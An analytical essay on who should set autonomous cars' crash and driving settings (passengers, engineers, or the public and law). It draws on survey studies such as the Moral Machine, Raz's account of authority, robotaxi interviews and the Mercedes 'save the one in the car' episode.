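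People can reasonably change their minds when they learn who will be in the car. A parent has good reason to care about her daughter's safety, and she now knows where her daughter would be in danger. But the change suggests that many people would be protecting particular individuals, not acting on a settled view about whose life should come first. That weakens Millar's idea that a setting expresses the user's moral commitments. It also creates a practical problem, since the same daughter may ride to school and walk home, and the setting her parent picks could depend on which journey the parent has in mind.

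The options a survey offers also matter. Takaguchi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which about 40 per cent of respondents chose to treat the two groups of possible victims equally when given that option. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes research in which people preferred a car to stay in its lane and brake hard, even when this would not produce the best result. None of the four choices in the British and Japanese survey matches that rule, so some respondents who chose to save the most lives might have chosen braking in lane if the survey had offered it.

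Most of these surveys also describe deaths as certain. The experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* varied the risk instead, and people became more willing to save the pedestrians as the pedestrians' risk grew. They tended to start choosing to save the pedestrians when the pedestrians' risk was still lower than the driver's. Like the German participants Krügel and Uhl tested, these people accepted some danger for the sake of others.

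### Imagining oneself in the road

Showing people the same crash from different viewpoints is one way to find out whether self-interest drives their answers. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) did this in virtual reality with 184 participants in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*. Each participant watched from inside the car, from a pedestrian's position, or as an uninvolved observer, and then said which of the car's two possible actions was more acceptable.

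In one scene, the car could hit two pedestrians or swerve into a parked van with two people on board. Nearly all participants preferred the van, whether they viewed the scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. When the researchers replaced the van with a cliff edge, only about half preferred to endanger the people in the car, and passengers were much less willing than pedestrians or observers to choose the cliff. Perspective made no clear difference when the choice was between two groups of pedestrians. People seem to favour themselves mainly when the danger inside the car looks extreme, so an ordinary crash with seat belts and airbags may divide passengers and pedestrians less than the tunnel problem does.

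A second experiment with 368 people used short online animations in which the car could swerve into a freight train. When a human was driving, the viewer's perspective affected how many pedestrians had to be in danger before participants favoured swerving. When the car drove itself, participants broadly agreed whether they watched as passengers, pedestrians or observers, and all favoured swerving more once it would save two pedestrians instead of one. This agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants a common rule, but the evidence is mixed. In virtual reality, the disagreement about the cliff did not clearly depend on whether a human or a computer was driving. Kallioinen and colleagues warn that responses to simplified dilemmas should not be the basis for law or ethics.

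### Would people refuse a car that gave them no choice?

Bonnefon and colleagues asked about regulation in their last two surveys. In the fifth, participants were more willing to have the law require self-sacrifice when software was driving than when a person was, but average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when the sacrifice would save ten people. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required the cars to minimise deaths.

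These participants' dislike of a law that might get them killed doesn't show that they wanted to choose a setting themselves. Without regulation, a manufacturer could still pick a car's rule and lock it, and participants might have welcomed a law that protected passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues add that they measured opinion at the beginning of a public debate, and that the gap might not last.

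Takaguchi and colleagues tested how three mandates would affect people's willingness to buy a driverless car. They first told people that engineers would need to program the cars in advance to respond to collisions, without describing any settings. They then asked how likely people were to buy such a car in ten years' time if it cost the same as an ordinary car and was safer. They counted any answer above 4 on a seven-point scale as likely. In the UK, 74 per cent were likely to buy one. When the researchers said that every car would have the same setting, the highest share under any of the three mandates was 47 per cent, for cars that save their occupants. In Japan, the share fell from 82 per cent to at most 60 per cent, for cars that save pedestrians.

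Takaguchi and colleagues infer that uptake would be highest if people could choose their settings. But the opening question didn't offer a choice of settings or name any. Some who said yes may not have thought about whom a car might sacrifice, and reading the options could have put them off. The researchers also asked about mandates after respondents had imagined a young relative in the car and in the road, which may have made any fixed rule look worse.

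Another of their results supports the inference better. Only 23 per cent of British and 21 per cent of Japanese respondents were unwilling to buy any of the three cars. The other 77 and 79 per cent would buy at least one, which is close to the original figures. A menu with all three settings would offer each of these people something acceptable.

Respondents were still answering about a road on which every car has the same setting. A woman might buy a car that puts pedestrians first if everyone else's does too, because the rule would protect her whenever she walked. If everyone could choose their own setting, she would give up protection in her car with no assurance that other people's cars would protect her on foot. She might then choose differently, or keep her old car.

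### The utility paradox

Takaguchi and colleagues use the term *utility paradox* for the possibility that a rule designed to save the most lives would cost lives by discouraging people from buying safer cars. An example with invented totals shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that ordinary cars cause 1,000 deaths a year, and that replacing one with a driverless car removes 90 per cent of its share. If a fraction $u$ of cars are driverless, the number of deaths is

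$$D = 1000(1-u) + 100u = 1000(1-0.9u)$$

The first term is deaths involving ordinary cars, and the second is deaths involving driverless ones. The table treats the survey answers as purchases.

| Country and policy | Uptake | Deaths, ordinary cars | Deaths, driverless cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, free choice (inferred) | 74% | 260 | 74 | 334 |
| UK, best-liked mandate | 47% | 530 | 47 | 577 |
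| Japan, free choice (inferred) | 82% | 180 | 82 | 262 |
| Japan, best-liked mandate | 60% | 400 | 60 | 460 |

In the UK, the mandate would lead to 243 more deaths a year than letting users choose. Selfish settings would reduce that advantage, but even an extreme case would not remove it. If every remaining driverless death happened in the worst version of the three-against-one crash from the previous section, and every user protected the occupant, each crash would kill three people instead of one. The 74 driverless deaths would become 222, bringing the total to 482, still fewer than the 577 under the mandate, even if the mandated cars minimise deaths. On these numbers, the death toll depends far more on how many people give up driving themselves than on how driverless cars behave in rare dilemmas.

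Pedestrians may still object to free choice. Suppose that half the people killed by ordinary cars are pedestrians and the rest are inside cars. Under the mandate, ordinary cars kill 265 pedestrians, and driverless cars kill none because, in this extreme example, they sacrifice their lone occupants. With free choice, ordinary cars kill only 130 pedestrians, but driverless cars set to protect their occupants kill another 222. Total deaths fall by 95, but pedestrian deaths rise by 87, to 352. Pedestrians would fare better with a more realistic mix of crashes and settings, but a lower total doesn't guarantee that fewer pedestrians die.

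The case for free choice also depends on how much the mandate would reduce uptake. If uptake fell only from 74 to 70 per cent, the mandate would lead to 36 additional deaths instead of 243, and selfish settings could cancel the benefit of free choice by raising deaths from driverless cars by about half. Stated intentions are a poor guide to a difference of that size. Respondents were imagining a purchase ten years away, and they gave up nothing by rejecting a car over its crash setting. At a dealership, they would also consider the price, the insurance and whether they could sleep on the way to work. Takaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that people may not buy what they say they would.

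The argument that a mandate would cause extra deaths also assumes that people who turned down a mandated car would keep driving ordinary ones. If they took a train or a robotaxi instead, most of those deaths would be avoided. The argument also assumes that the government has no better way to encourage people to switch, but Takaguchi and colleagues mention several. They estimate that a subsidy of about £4,000 might persuade Japanese buyers to accept cars that save the most lives, and they say that a government could start with personal settings and impose a mandate once driverless cars had largely replaced ordinary ones. It could also ban human driving, and uptake would then no longer depend on the settings.

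Even if all these conditions hold, the argument supports user choice only as a way to sell safer cars. If a mandate to protect occupants attracted more buyers than user choice did, the same reasoning would favour the mandate. Takaguchi and colleagues value autonomy separately and describe its agreement with the public interest as a happy convergence. But users whose right to choose depends on this convergence would lose that right if a mandate sold more cars. Their claim to decide is much weaker than that of a patient such as Jane, who may refuse treatment however many people would prefer her to accept it.

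### What robotaxi riders ask for

People who already use driverless cars can describe what they did as well as what they might do. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) is based on 22 rides taken by the researchers and on interviews, held in October and November 2025, with 18 people who had taken robotaxis in China. Deng and He describe their work as the first study of users' experiences of real robotaxi services. The interviewees were all between 19 and 29, so their views may not represent those of older passengers or parents.

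The riders in the study had first tried robotaxis because the rides were cheap, because friends recommended them, or because they were curious. One paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that might have cost about 30 in an ordinary taxi. These reasons give some reason to doubt that crash settings would dominate people's decisions. But the study included only people who had taken a ride, so it doesn't show how many others refused one, and hailing a taxi is a much smaller commitment than buying a car.

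Riders enjoyed controlling the temperature, music and windows without having to ask a driver. For the driving itself, they wanted to add stops, choose between routes, and select a faster or smoother ride. One man wanted to tell the car to hurry, or to drive gently because a pregnant passenger was on board. He also thought a robotaxi should sometimes bend traffic rules slightly, as long as its passengers stayed safe, but he did not mention the safety of anyone outside. These requests concern ordinary trade-offs between passengers' time and other people's risk. But Deng and He cite an earlier study in which users considered the trolley dilemma highly relevant to robotaxis and preferred cars that protect passengers first, so riders may care about crash settings when a researcher raises them.

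Interviews with blind and low-vision people suggest that control can also mean having a say in strategic decisions, not just handling the vehicle. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) reports that these passengers mainly wanted this kind of control, although some also wanted to sit in the driver's seat or feel the car's movement. They preferred to get information when they asked for it, and often found constant announcements stressful or patronising. Asking them to confirm an ethics setting before every trip might therefore annoy them, even if it was meant to show respect.

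One robotaxi rider was uneasy about handing a person's life to a machine, and more so when several people were travelling together. He said that if even one of them objected, they shouldn't take the robotaxi at all. This is stricter than the unanimity rule that follows from Millar's argument, which requires everyone's agreement only before the car may sacrifice its passengers.

Another rider, who had taken 20 to 30 trips, did not want to customise the car's speed because she feared that settings would make it hard to determine who was responsible for an accident. She thought the system would probably be to blame if she left the speed alone, but if she raised it and the car couldn't react in time, "that responsibility is entirely yours". Soltanzadeh and colleagues regard this transfer of responsibility as an advantage of adjustable settings, but she preferred to avoid it. Leaving the settings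 alone may not be enough to avoid responsibility, since a third rider suspected that he could be responsible for an accident merely because he had ordered the trip.

Her reluctance doesn't show that users lack authority over the speed, because a person may have the right to make a decision and still prefer that somebody else make it, as when a patient asks a doctor to choose a treatment. But the doctor has training and a duty of care, and the rider would need some reason to think that the people who set her taxi's speed have something similar.

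## The case for deciding by professional judgement

The engineers who set a robotaxi's speed have relevant training. They know the car's stopping distance on a wet road and how often its sensors miss a pedestrian, and a passenger usually knows neither. Their claim to decide, called *professional authority*, rests partly on this expertise.

The case for professional judgement also rests on a duty of care. In many countries a manufacturer must take reasonable care not to injure anyone its product could foreseeably harm, including people who never bought it. Passengers have duties to pedestrians too, but considering pedestrians' safety is not their full-time job.

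Professional judgement also makes accountability easier, because a company keeps records, can recall its cars, and is easier to sue than thousands of separate passengers. The company can't pass the decision to a second machine built to judge moral questions, because its engineers would have to decide what counts as a good judgement. AI4Europe (2021) published an argument that "machine ethics" rests on a confusion about what machines are, and that a real machine ethics would be aimed at the people who design and use them. That argument rules out blaming the car, but it doesn't settle whether the designer or the user is responsible.

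Finally, professionals may be better placed to treat everyone equally. A passenger who picks a crash setting has reason to favour herself, while an engineer who writes one rule for a whole fleet doesn't know who will be in any particular car and so has less reason to favour its occupants.

### When it makes sense to defer

These are reasons to trust professionals with some decisions, but they don't show which ones. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that a person normally has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons she already has by following that person's instructions than by working things out for herself.

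One of his examples is an arbitrator whom two people ask to settle a dispute. The arbitrator should base his decision on the reasons that apply to them, not on what suits him. Once he has decided, they should follow his decision instead of weighing the reasons again, or there would have been no point in asking him.

Raz's test can give different results for different people and subjects. A pharmacologist may have little reason to defer to the government about the safety of a drug, while her neighbour has plenty of reason to do so. Raz later stressed a further condition, that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Most people should choose their own spouses, for example, even if a committee would choose better.

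Braking distances pass this test easily. A car moving at speed $v$ covers some distance before its brakes act, and more while it slows down:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $t$ is the delay before braking and $a$ is the deceleration. Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the delay is half a second, and the deceleration is 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one. The car can stop in time from about 41 kilometres an hour on the dry road, but only from about 33 on the wet one. At 50 kilometres an hour on the dry road, it hits the child at about 32, though many people would expect the extra nine kilometres an hour to cause only a gentle bump. A passenger who doesn't want to hit a child therefore does better to accept the engineers' speed than to trust her own guess, and she loses little by not working it out herself.

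The same knowledge isn't enough for the engineers to decide what the car should do when it can't stop. In the tunnel problem, they can estimate how likely the passenger is to survive hitting the wall, but not how much her survival should count against the child's. Crisp suggested that nobody knows the right answer, and Millar thinks there is none. If either is right, engineers have no advantage in answering the question. A passenger might also reasonably want to make this decision herself, at least when she is the one giving up protection.

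Raz accepts that an authority can be useful just because people need a common rule, such as one on which side of the road to drive. That may be a reason to have a common crash rule, but a legislature could supply it as well as a carmaker could.

His account also fits passengers better than pedestrians. The engineers give the child in the road no instructions to follow. They decide how much danger she is in. She would probably welcome their choice of speed, since she wants the car to be able to stop. But in the tunnel, no decision can serve both her and the passenger. An arbitrator could settle the conflict if both sides had accepted one, but the child has not.

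### The range of acceptable options

Medicine has a workable way to divide decisions between experts and the people they serve. Clinicians know more about what a drug does, so they determine which treatments are acceptable for a condition. The patient then accepts or refuses within that range, because she knows more about which side effects she could live with. In 2005, the English Court of Appeal confirmed that a patient cannot require a doctor to give a treatment that the doctor considers contrary to her clinical needs. Someone with a cold, for example, may refuse antibiotics but can't insist on having them.

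The antibiotics example is useful because a doctor who refuses an unnecessary prescription protects strangers as well as the patient. Such prescriptions help resistant bacteria spread.

For a vehicle, the equivalent range would be the driving behaviours that competent engineers consider safe enough for everyone on the road. A passenger could choose a route or a gentler ride from that range, or decline to travel, but she could not order the car to do anything outside it.

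Doctors share a range of acceptable practice, which comes from clinical trials, published guidelines, and other doctors willing to testify that a colleague fell short. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes the beginnings of a similar range for cars. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has published models of a "competent and careful" driver as a benchmark for how an automated car responds when, for example, another car cuts in front of it. The measures include the gap between vehicles and the time left before a collision.

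But Suryana and colleagues point out that everyone benefits when a car avoids such a crash. The models are much less helpful where people's interests conflict and a pedestrian most needs a standard, as when a car approaches a crosswalk with a poor view.

Traffic law fills some of the gap, although engineers have to interpret it. Mercedes-Benz's *Responsibility for technological progress* describes how staff from the legal, development, product safety and certification departments spent months examining every German traffic regulation and working out how to implement it technically. This seems a sensible use of professional judgement, and few passengers could do it. The company still has considerable discretion, because a duty to take care near children, for example, doesn't specify a speed.

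A pedestrian is nobody's client in this process. A doctor's main duty is to the patient in front of him, and he can ask her what she wants. An engineer's duty of care extends to people in the road, but his employer's customers are in the car, and only they can take their business elsewhere. A safety engineer may argue for pedestrians out of conscience, but someone outside the company with a formal place in the review, such as a regulator or a road-safety organisation, would do that job more reliably.

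### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles about cases that existing standards do not settle. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, and their fields included motion planning, safety, psychology, ethics and law. The paper's text mentions seven countries, but its table of participants lists only the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel.

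The experts first explained what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. Suryana and colleagues sorted their answers into thirteen kinds of reason, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, passenger comfort, public acceptance and local custom. One expert wanted pedestrians and vehicle occupants to receive equal consideration. Another objected to restricting safety-critical features to people who could afford premium systems.

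They then watched a short video. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The car may not cross the solid double yellow lines into the other lane. That lane is empty, but according to the description, no safe passing zone is visible.

Several experts said the car should overtake anyway. They thought staying behind could hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger, and make the cyclist uneasy about the vehicle following him. Only one, the specialist in automated vehicle law, said explicitly that the car should stay behind. Five expected a human to take over and pass.

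From these answers, Suryana and colleagues infer an order of priority:

| Consideration | How the experts treated it |
|---|---|
| Safety | Came first and was not negotiable |
| Passenger comfort, efficiency, public acceptance | Secondary, and usually mentioned together with safety |
| Compliance with the law | The default, but open to exceptions when it conflicted with other aims |

User comfort therefore ranked below safety but could sometimes outrank the law. Suryana and colleagues recommend that cars take "pragmatic actions" when strictly obeying the law would reduce comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, as long as safety is fully maintained.

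The order is less firm than the table suggests, because the experts did not vote on it. The questions about the video were about what would happen and why, so experts who said what *should* happen were volunteering an opinion. The interview did include a question about whether the passenger's, the cyclist's or the road policymaker's wishes deserved most weight, but the paper leaves those answers for future work.

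The condition that safety must be fully maintained is also harder to apply than it sounds. One expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, and another cited it as a reason to pass. Road authorities paint double lines where they judge overtaking dangerous, perhaps because they know about a hidden bend. On Raz's account, the lines are useful because drivers follow them without deciding for themselves whether overtaking is safe. An expert who decides from a video that the empty lane makes overtaking safe loses that benefit, and if he writes his view into software, the benefit is lost in every car that runs it.

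Comfort sometimes mattered because of its effect on safety. One expert feared that an uncomfortable passenger might intervene and create a risky situation. That is a good reason for smooth merging, but it gives the passenger no claim to decide how the car drives, because comfort here is a means of keeping her from intervening.

### A passenger in a hurry

A robotaxi passenger who can't take over the driving can only ask the car to drive differently. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses an invented case of this kind to train engineers. A man on his way to a railway station selects "fastest route" and writes, "I'm late — please don't drive like a tourist". The car slows near a school, and he repeatedly tells it to go faster. Later it moves slowly and smoothly past cyclists and double-parked cars, and he misses his train by three minutes.

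He complains that "fastest" was misleading and that an ordinary taxi driver would have been less cautious. The operations team replies that the car followed its safety policy. The engineers add that the setting affected only the choice of route, not the safety margins or the resulting speed limits.

The engineers were right not to let him change those margins. He knew how much he wanted to catch the train, but he was in a poor position to judge the danger to children he might not have seen. He may also have overestimated how much time he would save by going faster. If the slow stretch by the school was 300 metres long, driving it at 30 kilometres an hour instead of 50 would have added about 14 seconds to his trip, far less than the three minutes by which he missed the train.

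His complaint about the label is much stronger. If the app had said that the setting would change the route but not the driving, he might have left earlier or taken the underground. A patient's consent means little if the doctor has described the treatment misleadingly, and the same should apply to a passenger's choice of ride. Professionals can be entitled to set the options and still wrong the user by describing them badly.

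His comparison with a taxi driver also has some merit. One of the experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed wanted cars to adapt their routes and driving style to passengers who want to get home quickly, and another warned that excessive caution disrupts traffic. If the car was slower than it needed to be, the passenger lost time for nothing. But that would be a reason for the engineers to revise the margin for everybody, using evidence about crashes, because one passenger's deadline doesn't show that the margin is too wide.

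### Is anyone an expert on whose life counts for more?

Anyone with a test track can check an engineer's claim about braking distance, but no comparable test can show whether a passenger's life should count for more than a pedestrian's. Philosophers who have spent their careers on such questions still disagree.

A defender of moral expertise could reply that ethicists know the arguments, notice inconsistencies, and have more time to think than a passenger setting up her car. This makes them useful advisers, but on Raz's account they have authority only if they are also better than the passenger at identifying what she has reason to do. When ethicists contradict one another, she has no obvious way to tell which one to trust.

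Another difficulty is that a company's "professional judgement" may depend on which profession it asks. Prégent and Grinbaum helped to develop training exercises and piloted them with engineers, research ethics committees, students and policymakers. Participants with a legal background quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical robustness and safety. Technical experts sometimes concentrated on one technical problem and overlooked other concerns. These observations were informal, and Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure what anyone learned, but the pattern is plausible.

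The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the German government, drew on several professions. According to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, and they deliberated for ten months. TUM's interview with one member, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, is headed "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

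Engineering News' *What’s right and what’s wrong in a world where machines drive us* quotes one of the commission's reasons. A driver who kills somebody in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, but may not be culpable. Courts make that judgement afterwards, considering the special circumstances, and the commission thought programmers could not readily turn it into instructions written in advance. The commission, which included engineers, was objecting to engineers' authority over dilemmas, but its reasoning would also count against a passenger who chose a crash setting months earlier.

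### Values that designers don't notice

Professionals can make moral decisions without realising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a search engine, which influences what people see by ranking results. An engineer may think of the ranking as a technical matter, but it encourages some choices and discourages others.

Another of Prégent and Grinbaum's invented cases shows how this might happen in a robotaxi. An elderly patient recovering from surgery orders a ride from a hospital on a rainy evening. The car chooses a pickup bay around the corner because stopping is restricted at the main entrance. When the app asks whether the pickup is convenient, the patient says no, and the app offers the entrance. As the car pulls in, an ambulance arrives, and the car stops in the ambulance's way. A remote operator takes two minutes to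 intervene.

The patient acted reasonably in answering the question a designer had chosen to ask, which was about convenience. Whoever was in the ambulance needed that entrance much more than she did, but the app didn't mention ambulances. In clinical terms, the designers offered her an option that should have been outside the range. They may not have seen the prompt as a moral decision, and so never asked whether they were entitled to make it.

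Giving users more control wouldn't have solved this problem, since user control is how the car ended up at the entrance. It would have helped if somebody from the hospital had reviewed the design.

### Selling to the people inside

The engineer who has no reason to favour passengers works for a company that does, since they are its customers.

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a manager of driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, seemed to confirm this suspicion. *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) reports that he told *Car and Driver* at the Paris Motor Show that a car which is sure of saving somebody should save that person, and added, "Save the one in the car."

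Von Hugo's engineering reason for putting occupants first was that crashes are chaotic, so a car that sacrifices its occupants to save people outside can't be sure what will happen to those people next. This is a fair point, but it doesn't support putting occupants first in general. Suppose that a car can either protect its one occupant with a probability of 0.9 or swerve and give each person outside a 0.6 chance of surviving. An impartial car would protect the occupant if there were one person outside, but it would swerve if there were two, because swerving would then save 1.2 people on average instead of 0.9. If the car knew what would happen on either course, as in the tunnel problem, his reason would give no grounds for favouring anyone.

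Morris observed that putting passengers first would seemingly make the cars more attractive to buyers. There is no evidence that this was von Hugo's motive, but when a company's technical argument also favours its customers, outsiders have good reason to want it checked independently.

The company soon retracted the position. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed a statement in which Daimler, Mercedes's parent company, said that von Hugo had been misquoted. Daimler denied that a programmer or a machine has any right to judge how much a person's life is worth, and said that German law forbids choosing one person over another. It also said that it had never decided in favour of occupants, that it aimed for the highest possible safety for all road users, and that it would implement the law and "what is deemed to be socially acceptable".

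It is hard to tell what von Hugo meant. Daimler said some of his words were missing, but *Car and Driver* had not heard of any error when Jalopnik contacted it. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* attributed the same position to Mercedes executives, but it used the same quotation, so it may not be independent confirmation. Jalopnik suspected no answer could have helped the company, because protecting occupants sounds monstrous and protecting pedestrians drives buyers away.

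If Daimler meant what it said, it was denying that it had the professional authority to decide whose life counts for more. It did not deny its authority over everyday decisions about speed and distance, which also distribute risk, and it could hardly build cars without making them. Neither the interview nor the correction showed how those cars would weigh a small risk to a passenger against a larger one to a cyclist.

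Commercial pressure doesn't always work against pedestrians. Mercedes-Benz reports that more than ten million of its passenger cars sold since 2012 have emergency braking for pedestrians. Manufacturers can evidently sell protection for people outside the car, perhaps because few drivers want to hit anyone. But emergency braking seldom requires occupants to give up much safety, so it is weak evidence of what manufacturers would do if protecting pedestrians required that sacrifice.

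### Codes of conduct and independent review

One reply to these objections is that professionals have obligations besides those to their employers. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". An engineer can cite that rule when refusing a manager who wants a shorter following distance to please customers.

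The rule is better at preventing negligence than at settling a trade-off between passengers and pedestrians, because both belong to the public. Its effectiveness also depends on who enforces it. A doctor can lose her licence for ignoring her profession's standards, but a programmer at a carmaker often doesn't need a licence.

Independent review could do more. Prégent and Grinbaum give trainees a list of 119 measures, and trainees usually choose up to eight. The measures include documenting changes to a system, asking several stakeholders for their views on fairness, keeping records that an external auditor could use, and turning the auditor's findings into design changes. The German commission recommended an independent public agency and suggested that it be a federal bureau for investigating accidents involving automated transport. Such an agency could examine crashes across all manufacturers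 and find out whether one company's cars were hitting more pedestrians than another's.

Reviewers could also notice some of the values that designers miss, if the reviewers don't all share the designers' background. A reviewer who cycles to work might have asked the experts in the overtaking study how they knew what the cyclist wanted.

An auditor can compare a car's behaviour with its maker's policy and report that the policy puts, say, twice as much weight on a passenger's injury as on a pedestrian's. But the auditor has no more expertise than the engineers did in deciding whether that is too much. Review makes the weight visible and has it examined by someone with no financial interest in it, but somebody still needs the standing to approve it on behalf of people who will never buy the car.

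## The case for deciding by public acceptance or by law

The public is an obvious choice to approve how much weight a car gives its passengers, since it includes people who will never buy the car. But an appeal to the public can rest on three different views. One is that majority approval makes a crash rule acceptable. Another is that this approval is evidence that the rule is right. The third is that a legislature is entitled to impose the rule, whatever the polls show.

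The claim that public approval makes a rule acceptable and the claim that approval is evidence for the rule can lead to different conclusions. Suppose most people in a country want cars to spare citizens before foreigners. If approval makes a rule acceptable, this one is acceptable. Someone who treats approval as evidence can discount the approval here, because prejudice explains it better than moral insight does. Authorisation by a legislature is different from *public acceptance*, which surveys measure, because a speed limit that most drivers dislike still binds them if a legislature passed it properly.

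### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected by far the most data on what people approve of. Its website showed visitors a driverless car about to crash. The car could stay on course or swerve, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each outcome killed between one and five characters, who included children, doctors, homeless people and dogs. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these decisions.

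Each dilemma varied several things at once, so the researchers estimated how much each of nine factors changed a character's chance of survival, averaging over the others. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters had a chance of survival 49 percentage points higher than old characters, which means visitors choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

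Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern is mainly Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern, where respondents also strongly favoured women and physically fit people. The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers was about equally strong in all three. If public approval made a rule acceptable, a car might have to change whom it spared when it crossed a border. Cars already have to adjust to different speed limits in different countries, but a child's claim to protection seems less likely to vary in this way.

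Visitors chose to take part, so even a huge sample may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues think their sample is arguably close to the internet-connected people who are interested in driverless cars. Among the nearly half a million visitors who also answered questions about themselves, men and women, older and younger people, and religious and less religious people leaned the same way on every factor, which makes a severe distortion less likely. But the website told visitors for certain who would die. It also asked what the car should do, not who should decide, so even a perfect sample would not show whether people wanted to impose their answers on one another.

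### Adding the option of equal treatment

The Moral Machine website gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore people's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which group a car should kill, and their answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. Of those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did so.

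Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that Bigman and Gray's wording made equal treatment look attractive, because it was the only one of the three options that did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray had described this option more neutrally in a second study, saying that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

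Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that "treat them equally" does not tell a car what to do. If a car has to hit either a man or a woman, ignoring gender does not determine which one it hits. Their experiment therefore offered 102 participants a rule that would decide without considering personal characteristics: staying on course, picking at random, or alternating between the groups.

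| How the researchers described equal treatment | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both groups equally (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, alternate or pick at random (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Hardly anyone wants cars to consider gender, however researchers ask. Opinion about age depends so much on the wording of the question that it is hard to say what the public thinks. The last row comes from a small sample, but the drop between the first two rows appeared in much larger samples.

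The two teams' results agree on passengers and pedestrians. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question in Bigman and Gray's first study except the one about saving more people. Awad and colleagues let 585,531 Moral Machine users set the importance of each factor with a slider. Users still favored the young and larger groups, but the most common position for passengers against pedestrians was the midpoint. The sliders started at an estimate based on each user's earlier answers, which may have influenced where people left them, although the pattern was similar among those who moved them. The public therefore seems to give little support to a law that puts either passengers or pedestrians first.

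The public's preferred alternative is less clear. Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules that Paulo and colleagues tested, with 76 per cent choosing it. But the only people at risk in their dilemmas were those the car might run over. If the car had to choose between a pedestrian in its lane and a passenger protected by an airbag, staying on course would usually kill the pedestrian.

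### Approval as evidence

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that public approval alone doesn't justify a policy. In smaller studies, many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race. But they think policymakers can't rely on moral theory alone either, because the theories conflict and are themselves based on the intuitions of a few philosophers.

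Their alternative adapts *reflective equilibrium*, John Rawls's method of adjusting one's judgements about cases and one's general principles until they fit together. CREP has roughly five steps:

1. Researchers collect the public's judgements about particular cases.
2. They screen out answers that depend on wording, order or mood, check that the sample represents the population, and where possible compare what people say with what they do.
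3. Small groups of citizens, such as citizens' juries, discuss the issue if this is feasible.
4. Policymakers, with help from experts and lay people, compare the remaining judgements with the leading ethical theories. A judgement gains weight with each theory that supports it.
5. They put the resulting policy into the democratic process.

Unlike Rawls's method, CREP leaves the moral theories unchanged. Policymakers drop a judgement that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues give no fixed rule for cases where the theories are divided, but they suggest giving more weight to theories that reflect the public's views.

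They apply the method to the Moral Machine using three theories. Utilitarianism favours whatever produces the most well-being. Contractualism, in the simplified form they use, favours what people would choose if they did not know which person in the crash they would be. The Kantian view forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others.

| Preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian view | Result |
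|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare more people | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Spare the young | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Against | Needs more deliberation and research |
| Spare women | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |

The strictest version of the Kantian view requires a coin toss to decide between saving one person and saving five. Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which only 2 of 109 people chose the coin toss. They suggest that it might be right to save a 10-year-old before an 80-year-old, but to toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

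The result for women is convincing, but the preference for the young should arguably not have passed the second step. Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine's data skew towards men in their twenties and thirties, but consider the preferences robust, partly because people gave the same answers to pictures as to written descriptions. Adding an option for equal treatment changed the answers about age far more than switching between pictures and text did, and a screen for framing effects ought to catch that. The preference for saving more people is better supported, as it was the only one in Bigman and Gray's first study that proved more popular than equal treatment.

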